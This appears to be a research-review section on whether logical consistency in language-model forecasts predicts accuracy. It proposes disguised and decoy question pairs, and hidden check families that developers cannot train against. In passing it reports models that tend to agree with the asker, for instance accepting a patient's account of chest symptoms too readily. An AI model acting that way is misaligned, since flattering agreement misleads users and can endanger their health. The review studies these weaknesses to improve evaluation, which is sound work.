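The estimates are imprecise because they come from at most 16 forecasters (eight models, each with and without step-by-step prompting), and the researchers excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Even with 16 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 would run from about 0 to 0.8, and the interval for −0.36 would include zero. The result for Cond is much firmer, since the interval for its correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.8 to 0.97. Paleka and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold for later models.

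They also cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common human misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception can give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar compared newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on their 14 stock-return questions. The average guaranteed profit varied almost a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

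The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. For 15 models, this implies that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about two places. The ranking by coherence was much more certain. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit but only 32 in Brier score.

This is the strongest evidence that coherent models tend to be more accurate, but the choice of subject may have favoured that result. Next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that knowledge helps very little. If the returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, a forecaster that always gave that distribution's probabilities would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, and all 15 models scored within about 0.011 of that. Models did badly mainly by departing from a sensible distribution.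 Departures that vary from question to question also make answers incoherent, so the same errors would worsen both accuracy and coherence. On a question about an election, a model could be perfectly coherent and still be less accurate than one that knew more about the candidates.

The theorem explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. Mistral's average profit of 0.199 means that, in a typical set, at least one answer had to change by about that much to make the set coherent. Correcting its answers would therefore have improved its Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, which is roughly 15% of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. For a set with a profit of 0.002, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004. So among the more coherent models, incoherence alone can't explain the differences in accuracy, and some shared cause is more likely.

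Several of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, so they may have memorized some of the returns. That would improve both accuracy and coherence, which could explain why the two go together. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that they tested only stock returns and have not shown that the models would keep the same order under different prompts.

### Consistent models that repeated medical mistakes

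A study of medical advice found the opposite pattern. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then measured how often the same model agreed that its output had that property. For instance, a model that has written an example of a concept should later accept that example as valid.

The study used 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two tests had the model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that a particular option became correct, then answer it. Four had it write an answer with a correct, wrong or incomplete explanation, then judge what it had written. The other six used examples and properties of concepts. Because guessing passes some tests more often than others, the researchers adjusted each score:

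adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

On a yes-or-no test, 90% agreement becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8.

They compared these scores with how often the models repeated 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations, all confirmed by doctors. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety and mentions emergency care only in case certain symptoms appear. The doctors thought it should have given urgent safety instructions first.

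The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and epilepsy, and fitted the model

log[y/(1 − y)] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C,

where y is the expected share of mistakes repeated, A is accuracy on related questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA, and C is the adjusted consistency score. Including A controls for medical knowledge. As one would hope, β₁ was negative (−1.73), so models with better exam results repeated fewer mistakes. But β₂ was positive (1.12), so at the same level of exam accuracy, more consistent models repeated more.

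The effect is moderate. An increase in C of one standard deviation (0.21) multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by e^(1.12 × 0.21), or about 1.26. A model that would have repeated 50% of the mistakes would instead repeat about 56%.

The evidence for it is fragile. The p-value was 0.036 after allowing for similarities among results from the same model or concept. The medical analysis left out Gemini 3 Pro and probably included nine models, judging by its 440 combinations of model and concept. With so few models, one or two unusual ones could account for the result. Removing the test with incomplete explanations cut β₂ to 0.62 and raised the p-value to 0.24.

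That test can also penalize good behaviour. Suppose a model is asked for an incomplete explanation but gives a complete one, then correctly judges it to be complete. The test counts this as inconsistent.

A more general problem is that "yes" is the consistent answer on ten of the 12 tests. A model that always answered "yes" would pass those ten without remembering or understanding what it had written. Such a model might also accept a patient's own explanation of their symptoms too readily, which would produce the reported pattern even if consistency itself did no harm. The study did not test this possibility, but Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a tendency to agree is hard to separate from what they wanted to measure.

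This result is weak evidence that consistency makes models less safe. It is better evidence against assuming that a model is reliable because it approves its own work, since models that more often approved their own work repeated at least as many known mistakes as the others.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Many systems use a simpler measure of consistency, asking a model the same question several times and treating agreement as a sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each participant asked each assigned question 50 times.

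Agreement was the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. Across questions, all 12 rank correlations between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer were positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and test. Agreement therefore helped predict correctness, but it left most of the variation in correctness unexplained.

The largest model was the most consistent on GPQA, but its accuracy improved the least when only its consistent answers were counted. The table compares the accuracy of all its most common answers with the accuracy of those that at least 80% of the samples agreed on.

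| Model on GPQA | Most common answer wrong | Reached 80% agreement | Wrong at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, requiring 80% agreement reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%. For GPT-4.1 mini, the same requirement reduced it from 48% to 36%, or from 42% to 28% with step-by-step reasoning. These models are old, and the study didn't include models trained to reason at length, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

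Some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. In a smaller experiment with 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same most common answer across the shuffled versions on only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Asking a model the same question more times doesn't help if its most common answer is wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Out of 50 answers, about 35 will usually be the wrong one, so the majority will almost never be right. Extra samples show more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but they don't test whether the most common one is correct.

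Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that such preferences explain most of the agreement on wrong answers. They simulated models that had fixed preferences on each question but otherwise answered independently each time. For the GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. They conclude that agreement is evidence of varying strength that an answer is correct, but doesn't guarantee it.

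Agreement is also a less useful sign of accuracy when a model almost always agrees with itself. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models general-knowledge questions ten times each and called an answer consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% of questions and right on 81% of those, compared with 59% of all questions. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of questions and right on 81% of those, almost exactly its overall accuracy. Because it was inconsistent on so few questions, nearly all its errors were among its consistent answers.

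Raising the temperature made Llama 3 8B consistent on only 11% of questions, but 94% of those answers were right. Its overall accuracy fell to 43%. Extra randomness can thus make consistency a better sign of correctness, because the model stays consistent only when it strongly favors one answer.

Changing the question is another way to expose weak preferences, and it helped in the finance experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But no method that looks for disagreement can find an error that a model repeats every time. The same paper cites research in which such methods did worse than chance on these errors.

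Checking an answer with a different model helps less than one might expect, because both models can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong. Ding calculated that their general preferences among the options would produce a match only 38% of the time. Shared training data or faulty questions could explain the additional matches.

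### Choosing a model and trusting an answer

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models helps a tester choose a model, while a correlation across one model's answers helps a user decide which answers to trust. Either correlation can exist without the other. Agreement between answers predicted correctness within both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's answers agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's and were no more accurate.

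The medical study shows the reverse. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, β₂ fell from 1.12 to 0.15, with a p-value of 0.66. More consistent models repeated more mistakes, but a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept. The study could have missed a real effect within models because it had little data. The spread of the scores implies that each model took each test only once per concept, and for half of the model-concept pairs, the data amounted to the equivalent of fewer than two mistakes.

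The forecasting correlations also compare models, so they don't show that a model's forecasts are more accurate in groups with no violations than in groups with large ones. A tester could check this by sorting one model's resolved questions into two equally difficult sets according to the size of their violations, then comparing the sets' Brier scores.

### Coherence and repetition

Logical coherence also requires more than repetition. A model can repeat an answer without any reason for it, but related questions often require different answers that fit together. In tests by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers, yet its answers to different questions were incoherent.

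*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives a small example of repeatability without accuracy. It compared two models that rated other models' responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 92.3% of the time, but Llama's ratings matched human ratings less closely.

This difference may help explain the uneven correlations for forecasters. The paraphrase check is close to asking the same question twice, and the negation check adds only a subtraction. Both were poor predictors of accuracy on the news questions. Cond requires three different probabilities to fit together, and it was a good predictor of accuracy on both sets of questions. The tests in the medical study are closer to repetition, since most of them only ask a model to confirm a description of something it has just written. The study's result therefore doesn't contradict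 the finding that coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

### When a developer has optimized the score

The researchers found the positive correlations in existing models that they had not modified. Better training could make such models' estimates less noisy, which would improve both consistency and accuracy. Raising the consistency score directly would not necessarily improve accuracy.

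The experiments on correcting and training models fit this explanation. The Negation version of ArbitrageForecaster became more consistent on negation but less accurate. Half of Dragonevskiy's first penalized runs ended in uninformative answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training for accuracy reduced violations on most checks, but not on negation.

A correlation between consistency and accuracy measured on models that weren't trained on the checks can't be used to predict the accuracy of a model that was. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has trained a model this way. A tester can look for signs of it by plotting the new model's violations and Brier score on resolved questions alongside those of older models. If the new model is much less accurate than its low violation score would suggest, the correlation doesn't apply to it, and its violation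 score on unresolved questions is a poor guide to the accuracy of those forecasts.

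## Telling recognition from reasoning with matched questions

To find out whether a model passes a check by recognition, a tester can vary the wording and the logic of question pairs separately. In an overt pair, the wording shows the logical relation, usually with "not". A disguised pair has the same relation without that signal. A decoy pair is worded like two opposites but isn't logically opposed.

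| Pair | First question | Second question | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Is it true that the share price will close above 100 on Friday? | Is it true that the share price will not close above 100 on Friday? | They sum to 1 |
| Disguised | Is it true that the share price will close above 100 on Friday? | Is it true that the share price will close at 100 or less on Friday? | They sum to 1 |
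| Decoy | Is it true that more than 10 mm of rain will fall on Friday? | Is it true that less than 5 mm of rain will fall on Friday? | They sum to 1 minus the chance of 5 to 10 mm |

The two questions in the decoy pair don't cover every outcome. If 7 mm falls, the answer to both is no. In a real test, all three pairs should share the same first question, so that only the second varies. For the share price, the decoy could ask whether the price will close below 95.

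Disguising a pair of questions removes a particular cue, but others may remain. "Above 100" and "100 or less" avoid the word "not", but they name the same number and point in opposite directions from it, which a model could also learn to recognize. The Senate question about men holding at least 50 seats removes that cue too. A tester can write several versions with fewer and fewer cues and see when the model's answers stop being consistent.

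The wording of the overt question also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a negated question such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. Starting every question with "Is it true that" mostly avoids this.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to questions from ten existing tests, usually changing the right answer. One edit, about an astronaut's career, changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked". A model passed a contrast set only if it got the original and every edited version right. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a text, one model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it passed 39% of the sets.

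A decoy uses the same kind of edit to change the relation between two questions instead of the answer to one, so the tester doesn't need to know either answer.

Disguised questions resemble the invariance tests in CheckList, a method from *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020). An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the output, such as the place name in a complaint about an airline. CheckList also has directional tests, which specify which way the output may change, and neither kind of test needs an answer key.

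One of their results shows why a tester needs both kinds of change. RoBERTa, an early language model they had trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, was right 91.3% of the time on the standard test. It made no mistakes on pairs like "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which differ in meaning. It was wrong 88.6% of the time on pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which their test counts as equivalent. Both results would follow if the model treated two questions as different whenever only one contained "not". A tester who used only the first kind of pair would have concluded that RoBERTa understood negation.

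### What each kind of forecaster would answer

Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a 30% chance of more than 10 mm of rain, 20% of 5 to 10 mm, and 50% of less than 5 mm. The table shows what each pair of answers would add up to for this forecaster and three others. The overt and disguised pairs are about whether more than 10 mm will fall.

| Forecaster | Overt pair, separate sessions | Disguised pair, separate sessions | Decoy pair, one prompt |
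|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent reasoner | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Recognizer | 1 | Often well above or below 1 | 1 |
| Constant answerer (always 50%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy but honest forecaster | Scattered around 1 | Scattered around 1 just as widely | Scattered around 0.8 |

When the second question asks about "10 mm or less" in a separate session, the recognizer has no cue to subtract from 1, so it makes a new estimate. If it gives 30% to "more than 10 mm" and 85% to "10 mm or less", the total is 115%. Only the decoy pair distinguishes the constant answerer from the coherent reasoner.

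A total of 100% on the decoy pair isn't a violation by itself, because a forecaster might believe that 5 to 10 mm is impossible. The tester should therefore ask about 5 to 10 mm in another session. If the recognizer answered 30% and 70% to the decoy pair and now answers 20%, its three probabilities sum to 120%. The constant answerer's three answers of 50% sum to 150%.

The tester can also run a directional test by replacing "less than 5 mm" with "less than 2 mm". The new event is harder to satisfy, so its probability can't be higher. As the gap between the two questions' ranges widens, a coherent forecaster's total will usually fall, while the totals of the recognizer and the constant answerer will stay at 1.

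Matched questions can't expose a forecaster that is certain of a single outcome, because it obeys all of these rules too.

### Why decoys need a shared prompt

Decoys are most useful in joint elicitation, where the model sees both questions at once. It may mistake "more than 10 mm" and "less than 5 mm" for opposites and make its answers sum to 1. In separate sessions, it sees only one of the questions. Even if it works out the opposite of "less than 5 mm", it gets "5 mm or more", which won't push its answer towards 1 minus its estimate for "more than 10 mm". A model that relies on recognition may therefore answer the decoy pair the same way as one that reasons.

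The tester should ask the two questions in a disguised pair in separate sessions, because a model that sees both in one prompt could subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second.

A model could still pass a mildly disguised pair by working out the opposite question and reconciling its two answers, since the opposite of "10 mm or less" is obvious. The Senate example is harder to pass this way, because the natural opposite of "men will hold at least 50 seats" is "men will hold fewer than 50 seats", which doesn't mention women. Reconciling those two answers won't help if the model's estimates about men don't match its estimates about women.

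Experiments on puzzles suggest that decoys can mislead models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't with these numbers, but they can if there are 15 purple and 15 yellow, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

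The researchers made 97 puzzles easy in this way. They then changed the subject matter of 64 of the easy versions but kept the logic the same, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine models on those 64.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy look-alike | Same easy logic, new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
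| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better on the puzzles with new words than on the look-alikes. Some of the mistakes on the look-alikes therefore came from the puzzles' resemblance to famous ones, not from an inability to handle the logic. The effect was small for o3, the best model, whose five-point difference amounts to about three puzzles. Newer models have replaced all nine, and the puzzles didn't ask for probabilities.

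### The recognition gap

The recognition gap measures how much more often, or how much more badly, a model violates a relation when the wording doesn't reveal it. It is the average violation on disguised pairs minus the average violation on overt pairs:

G = mean |F(P) + F(D) − 1| − mean |F(P) + F(N) − 1|.

P is the first question, N is its overt negation, and D is the disguised question about the same event as N. The tester asks every question in a separate session.

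In an example with invented numbers, a model's average violation is 0.12 on disguised pairs and 0.02 on overt pairs, so G is 0.10. Asking the same questions again shows that random variation alone would produce violations of about 0.02. That accounts for all of the violation on overt pairs but only a small part of it on disguised pairs.

Li and colleagues give a way to estimate this noise by asking each overt pair twice. Suppose a model answers 0.30 and 0.70 the first time, then 0.33 and 0.69 the second. The sum has moved by 0.02. The tester divides this by √2 to get 0.014, because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as a single sum. The average of these values over all pairs estimates the violation that a coherent model with the same noise would show.

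If the invented figures are root-mean-square averages and the noise is independent of the systematic error, the squares of the noise and the systematic error add up to the square of the measured violation. The systematic part of the disguised violation is then √(0.12² − 0.02²), or about 0.118, so noise contributes little to the measured 0.12. The tester also has to measure noise separately for each wording. If repeating the disguised questions gave a noise level of 0.11, most of the gap would come from unstable answers.

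Averaging a model's answers over many repeats of each question can hide instability. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to each of two opposite questions. Its answers to each question average 0.5, so the two averages sum to 1, but the sums of individual pairs miss 1 by 0.3 on average. A report should therefore include the violation both before and after averaging.

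Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked some questions in three wordings and separated violations that persisted across all three from those that varied. Violations were measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average violation of 0.26. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini but 0.11 for GLM, which could have been zero given the uncertainty, so averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini.

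Using more matched sets also makes the estimate more precise. If the difference between the disguised and overt violations had a standard deviation of 0.15 across sets (another invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for an average difference of 0.10 would run from about 0.03 to 0.17 with 20 sets, and from about 0.08 to 0.12 with 200. If the tester records only whether each pair passes, they can use the matched-pairs test that Jiang and colleagues used for token bias.

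Comparing gaps between models is harder because a model that gives answers near 0 or 1 has less room for small violations, so its gap may be smaller just because it is more confident. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared two systems on pairs where both gave similar probabilities for the first question.

### When the disguised question is harder

A recognition gap could appear because the disguised questions are harder to understand, and a misreading can look like incoherence. In one of Potash's examples, the prompt described 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some quickly. Potash asked for the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of its production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro's other answers were all correct and implied 0.605, but it answered 0.6735. That is exactly the success rate among the batteries that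 had in fact been charged slowly, so the model had answered a different question from the one Potash asked.

A tester can check for misunderstanding by giving the model possible outcomes, such as share price closes of 99, 100 and 101. In separate sessions, the tester asks whether "will not close above 100" and "will close at 100 or less" would be true for each outcome. The close of 100 is the most useful, because a model that treats "at 100 or less" as "below 100" will get it wrong. If the model classifies every outcome correctly under both wordings but its probabilities still disagree, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

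The tester should also check whether the model can state the relation, by showing it both statements in another session and asking whether exactly one must be true or both could be false. Some pairs should be decoys, so that a model can't do well by always answering "exactly one".

The tester can then recalculate the gap using only the questions the model understood. If the invented gap of 0.10 fell to 0.01, difficulty would explain most of it. If it fell only to 0.09, recognition would be a much better explanation.

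Testing whether a model understands each question matters more than testing whether it can identify how they are related. A coherent forecaster has to understand both questions, but it doesn't have to notice the relation, because answers drawn from the same probability distribution will be consistent anyway. So if a model understood both questions separately, failing to identify the relation doesn't excuse a violation. Identifying the relation also doesn't prove that the model used it to answer.

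Matching the questions' difficulty in advance also helps. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, and nobody answered questions they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited versions. Their largest drop, from 95.2% to 88.4%, was on questions about whom a passage refers to. The edits therefore made some questions harder for people, but usually not by much.

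*IsoSci* (2026), a collection of paired science problems with the same structure, used a language model to rate each pair for logical equivalence and similar difficulty. This takes less work, but the ratings don't measure how hard the tested model finds the questions. A more direct control is to make some overt questions long and awkward and some disguised ones short and plain. If violations vary with the length of the question rather than with whether it contains "not", difficulty is the more likely cause.

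Models may have trouble connecting different words for the same thing, even when each sentence is clear. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) tested this by varying how logic problems referred to the same concepts. Accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.24, and the models often translated one concept into several different logical symbols. Telling them to keep the symbols consistent and giving them examples made no significant difference. So a note in the prompt saying that two phrases mean the same thing may not remove this difficulty.

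Some variation between versions of a problem is normal, even when none is meant to be harder. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses five problems for each logical structure, each with different statements. At a reasoning depth of four, Qwen3-235B solved 71% of the problems but got all five right for only 50% of the structures. The second figure would also be 71% if success depended only on the structure, and about 18% if the results on the five problems were independent. Both the structure and the particular words therefore seem to have mattered, although these estimates are rough and repeating an identical problem might also have changed some answers.

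To interpret a recognition gap, the tester therefore needs a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much rewording alone changes the model's answers. For a share price quoted to the cent, the tester could compare the model's probabilities for "above 100" and "100.01 or more", which mean the same thing. If these differ by about as much as the sums for the disguised pairs differ from 1, the model may be sensitive to any new wording. Its agreement on overt pairs would still depend on the wording, but the word "not" might not be the cause. The two overt questions are otherwise almost identical, and repeated text can also make estimates agree.

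### The closest experiments

Li and colleagues came close to comparing overt and disguised pairs in their September 2026 experiment with three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The last two questions describe the same event, but only the first of them uses "not".

When Li and colleagues took Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the first piece of its answer, the model gave too little probability to this event in both forms, so the word "not" can't be the whole problem. The model rejected both a label and its negation on 196 of 480 pairs. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when a description lists its parts. This tendency could have created a gap unrelated to recognition, but neither Qwen nor the commercial system Jev showed it.

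Asking about all three labels also showed, without an answer key, which questions Jev answered badly. The probabilities of the three labels must average one-third, and those of their negations two-thirds. Jev's averages were 0.380 and about 0.67 (the second is calculated from the reported totals), so most of its excess probability was in the questions without "not".

In October 2026, Imel and Qi tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 24 situations with exactly two outcomes. Their main test disguised the opposition by describing both outcomes positively, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". A secondary test made it overt by replacing the second description with an explicit negation. Each prompt also gave the model its own previous probability and those of simulated neighbours, adjusted to match the claim.

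All three models violated the sum rule in this benchmark. The violations were two to ten times larger than the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase, so general sensitivity to wording explains only part of them. The prompts without evidence defined the two possible outcomes, which makes it less likely that the models didn't know one of them had to happen. But reacting to other people's estimates is a different task from making a forecast, and the models were small.

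Potash's experiment used seven much stronger models and a better-hidden relation between the questions. In one case, the model read reports about whether a factory would close, along with each source's record. Potash then asked separately how likely the factory was to close, how likely it was that one newspaper was careful, how likely the closure was if the newspaper was careful, and how likely it was if the newspaper was careless. The last three answers determine what the first should be, but nothing in the question about the factory suggests that a question about the newspaper will follow.

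On simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" sum to 1, the typical error was at most 0.02 for every model. On the hidden relation, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent violations of 0.27 to 0.35 in log-odds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by no more than about two percentage points on average. This contrast between the simple checks and the hidden relation resembles a recognition gap, but the hidden relation was also different and harder, because the models had to infer how reliable the newspaper was before using that information.

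None of these studies put decoy pairs in one prompt to test whether a model would force its probabilities to sum to 1. Dragonevskiy used decoys, but to train a trader, and the test of an unfamiliar negation phrase replaced one overt signal with another. None of the studies measured a recognition gap on real forecasts while controlling for difficulty with outcome and relation tests, so the size of that gap in the strongest current models is unknown.

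A first experiment doesn't have to be expensive. Potash's runs used at least 1,590 prompts per model and cost between $0.62 and about $70 each. If each matched set takes three sessions, and each session is run twice to measure noise, 1,590 prompts would cover 265 sets.

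## Building a test set that cannot be anticipated

Matched questions show whether a model depends on a particular cue, but they stop working once developers learn which cues testers use and can train the model on them. Testers therefore need questions that developers can't predict but that are still valid. The table gives a step-by-step procedure.

| Step | Superficial strategy it blocks | Main cost |
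|---|---|---|
| Define the events formally, then write several wordings of each | Agreement that depends on one phrase | More sessions, and more chances to change the meaning by accident |
| Include full partitions, conditional questions and linked events | Constant answers | Larger sets and harder questions |
| Verify every relation | None (it prevents false violations) | Human time |
| Keep some families of relations and wordings unpublished, and draw from them at random | Training on the checks | Outsiders can't inspect the questions beforehand |
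| Ask each question in its own session, and repeat some | Calculating one answer from another | Asking 14 questions five times takes 70 sessions |
| Score the whole set together | Passing small checks with answers that don't fit together overall | The number of atoms can double with each new event |
| Measure informativeness, and add questions with known outcomes | Coin-flip answers, unfounded certainty and imitation of a mistaken person | An answer key for part of the test |

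### Starting with the events

Andrews recommends generating the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways. Suppose the tester divides next year's inflation into four ranges (below 2%, 2% to 3%, 3% to 4%, and 4% or more) and also considers whether the central bank will cut interest rates. Combining the four ranges with the two rate outcomes gives eight atoms, and every event is a set of atoms, so the tester knows how any two events are related before writing any questions. The tester can then describe the same event as either "inflation will be at least 3%" or "goods that cost $100 now will cost at least $103 in a year".

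Some relations are much easier to satisfy by luck than others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures this by assuming that a model accepts or rejects each statement at random. If a share s of the possible combinations of answers satisfies the relation, the relation carries −log₂ s bits of information. Random answers satisfy transitivity in seven of eight cases, so it carries only 0.19 bits. An implication carries 0.42 bits and a negation 1 bit. By the same formula, a partition into four ranges carries 2 bits, because only four of the 16 combinations accept exactly one range.

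They then scored 12 small pretrained models on whether they satisfied each relation better than chance. On negation, the models did so in only 16% to 23% of examples. On transitivity, the range was 35% to 81%, and larger models usually did worse. These scores come from the models' next-word predictions, so they are weak evidence of the probabilities a current assistant would state. Richardson and colleagues also warn against using only the most demanding relations, because a model may fail them all, while weaker relations can reveal partial knowledge.

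Partitions catch a forecaster that gives the same answer to every question, unless that answer happens to make the total 100%. Andrews and Sarkar listed all four ranges in every prompt, which testers should avoid because a forecaster that knows nothing about the subject could count the ranges and answer 25% each time.

Conditional questions fit into the same linear program as the other events. A bet on Q given P is refunded if P doesn't happen, so its profit is still proportional to the stake. Suppose a model answers 50% for P, for Q given P, and for P and Q together. A trader can buy 0.2 of a bet on P and 0.4 of a bet on Q given P, and sell 0.4 of a bet on P and Q together.

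| Outcome | Bet on P | Bet on Q given P | Bet sold on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| P without Q | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Not P | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The trader makes 0.1 whatever happens, twice the profit from a negation pair of 0.5 and 0.6.

### Linked and dispersed events

A tester can also learn more from a fixed number of questions by choosing events that constrain each other tightly. When Andrews and Sarkar added joint events to separate forecasts for two stocks, the average guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events to a set can never lower its guaranteed profit, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking the stocks. They therefore ran another comparison in which every set had eight events.

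For two stocks, A and B, every set included the probability that A's return would fall in each of four ranges. A linked set also paired one of A's ranges with each of B's four ranges, giving four joint events whose probabilities must sum to the probability of that one range. A dispersed set instead added one joint event for each of A's ranges, so this constraint did not apply.

Suppose a model gives A's ranges 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, and gives the four joint events 6%, 5%, 4% and 2%. In a linked set built on the first range, the joint events should sum to 15%, but they sum to 17%. A trader can spread the stake over the five bets and guarantee a profit of 0.02/5 = 0.004. The same numbers would pass in a dispersed set, because each joint event only has to be no more probable than its own range of A.

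The linked sets allowed an average of 0.00097 more profit than the dispersed ones (95% confidence interval 0.00081 to 0.0012). In a similar experiment with one stock over two days, the difference was 0.0021 (0.0019 to 0.0023), about as large as the average profit in the standard experiment.

A tester can expose more incoherence with eight linked questions than with eight dispersed ones. But these results don't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. A linked set imposes one more equation, so a forecaster with equally large random errors on every question would also do worse on it.

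### Verifying the relations

When a language model writes the questions, some of them won't have the intended relation to each other. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write combined questions and used a separate verifier call to reject faulty sets. One example in their instructions pairs the question of whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 with the question of whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The second follows from the first only if the world's population in 2050 is at least 6 billion, so the verifier should reject the pair. It should accept a pair that defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people in one question and more than 10 in the other, since anything that meets the first definition also meets the second.

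Humans should also check a sample, which has to be large if violations are rare. Richardson and colleagues filtered their examples with a language model, then read 50 at random and judged the quality to be high overall. Even if a reader found no faults in 50 examples, the true fault rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), enough to account for every violation by a model that fails 5% of its checks. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 examples without a fault. A safeguard that takes less work is to read every set that the model fails, because a faulty relation matters most when it produces a false violation.

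Questions also have to be sensible. To avoid combinations such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production by 2040, Paleka and colleagues had a language model score how relevant the questions in 2,000 possible combinations were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. The filter is rough, since their published examples still include the one about space revenue and control of the House of Representatives. They also wrote each combination as an ordinary question instead of listing two questions and naming the logical operation, because a special format might make models behave differently.

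### Keeping families of checks private

The tester should hold back whole families of relations and wordings, because a developer who knows the pattern behind the questions can prepare a model for them without seeing the questions themselves. Dragonevskiy removed test statements that exactly matched training statements, but the rest still came from the same families of templates, so a model could have learned the templates and done well on statements it had never seen. Holding back relations matters too. ArbitrageForecaster's Negation version had fewer violations on negation but more on And and Cond, which a test of negation alone would have missed.

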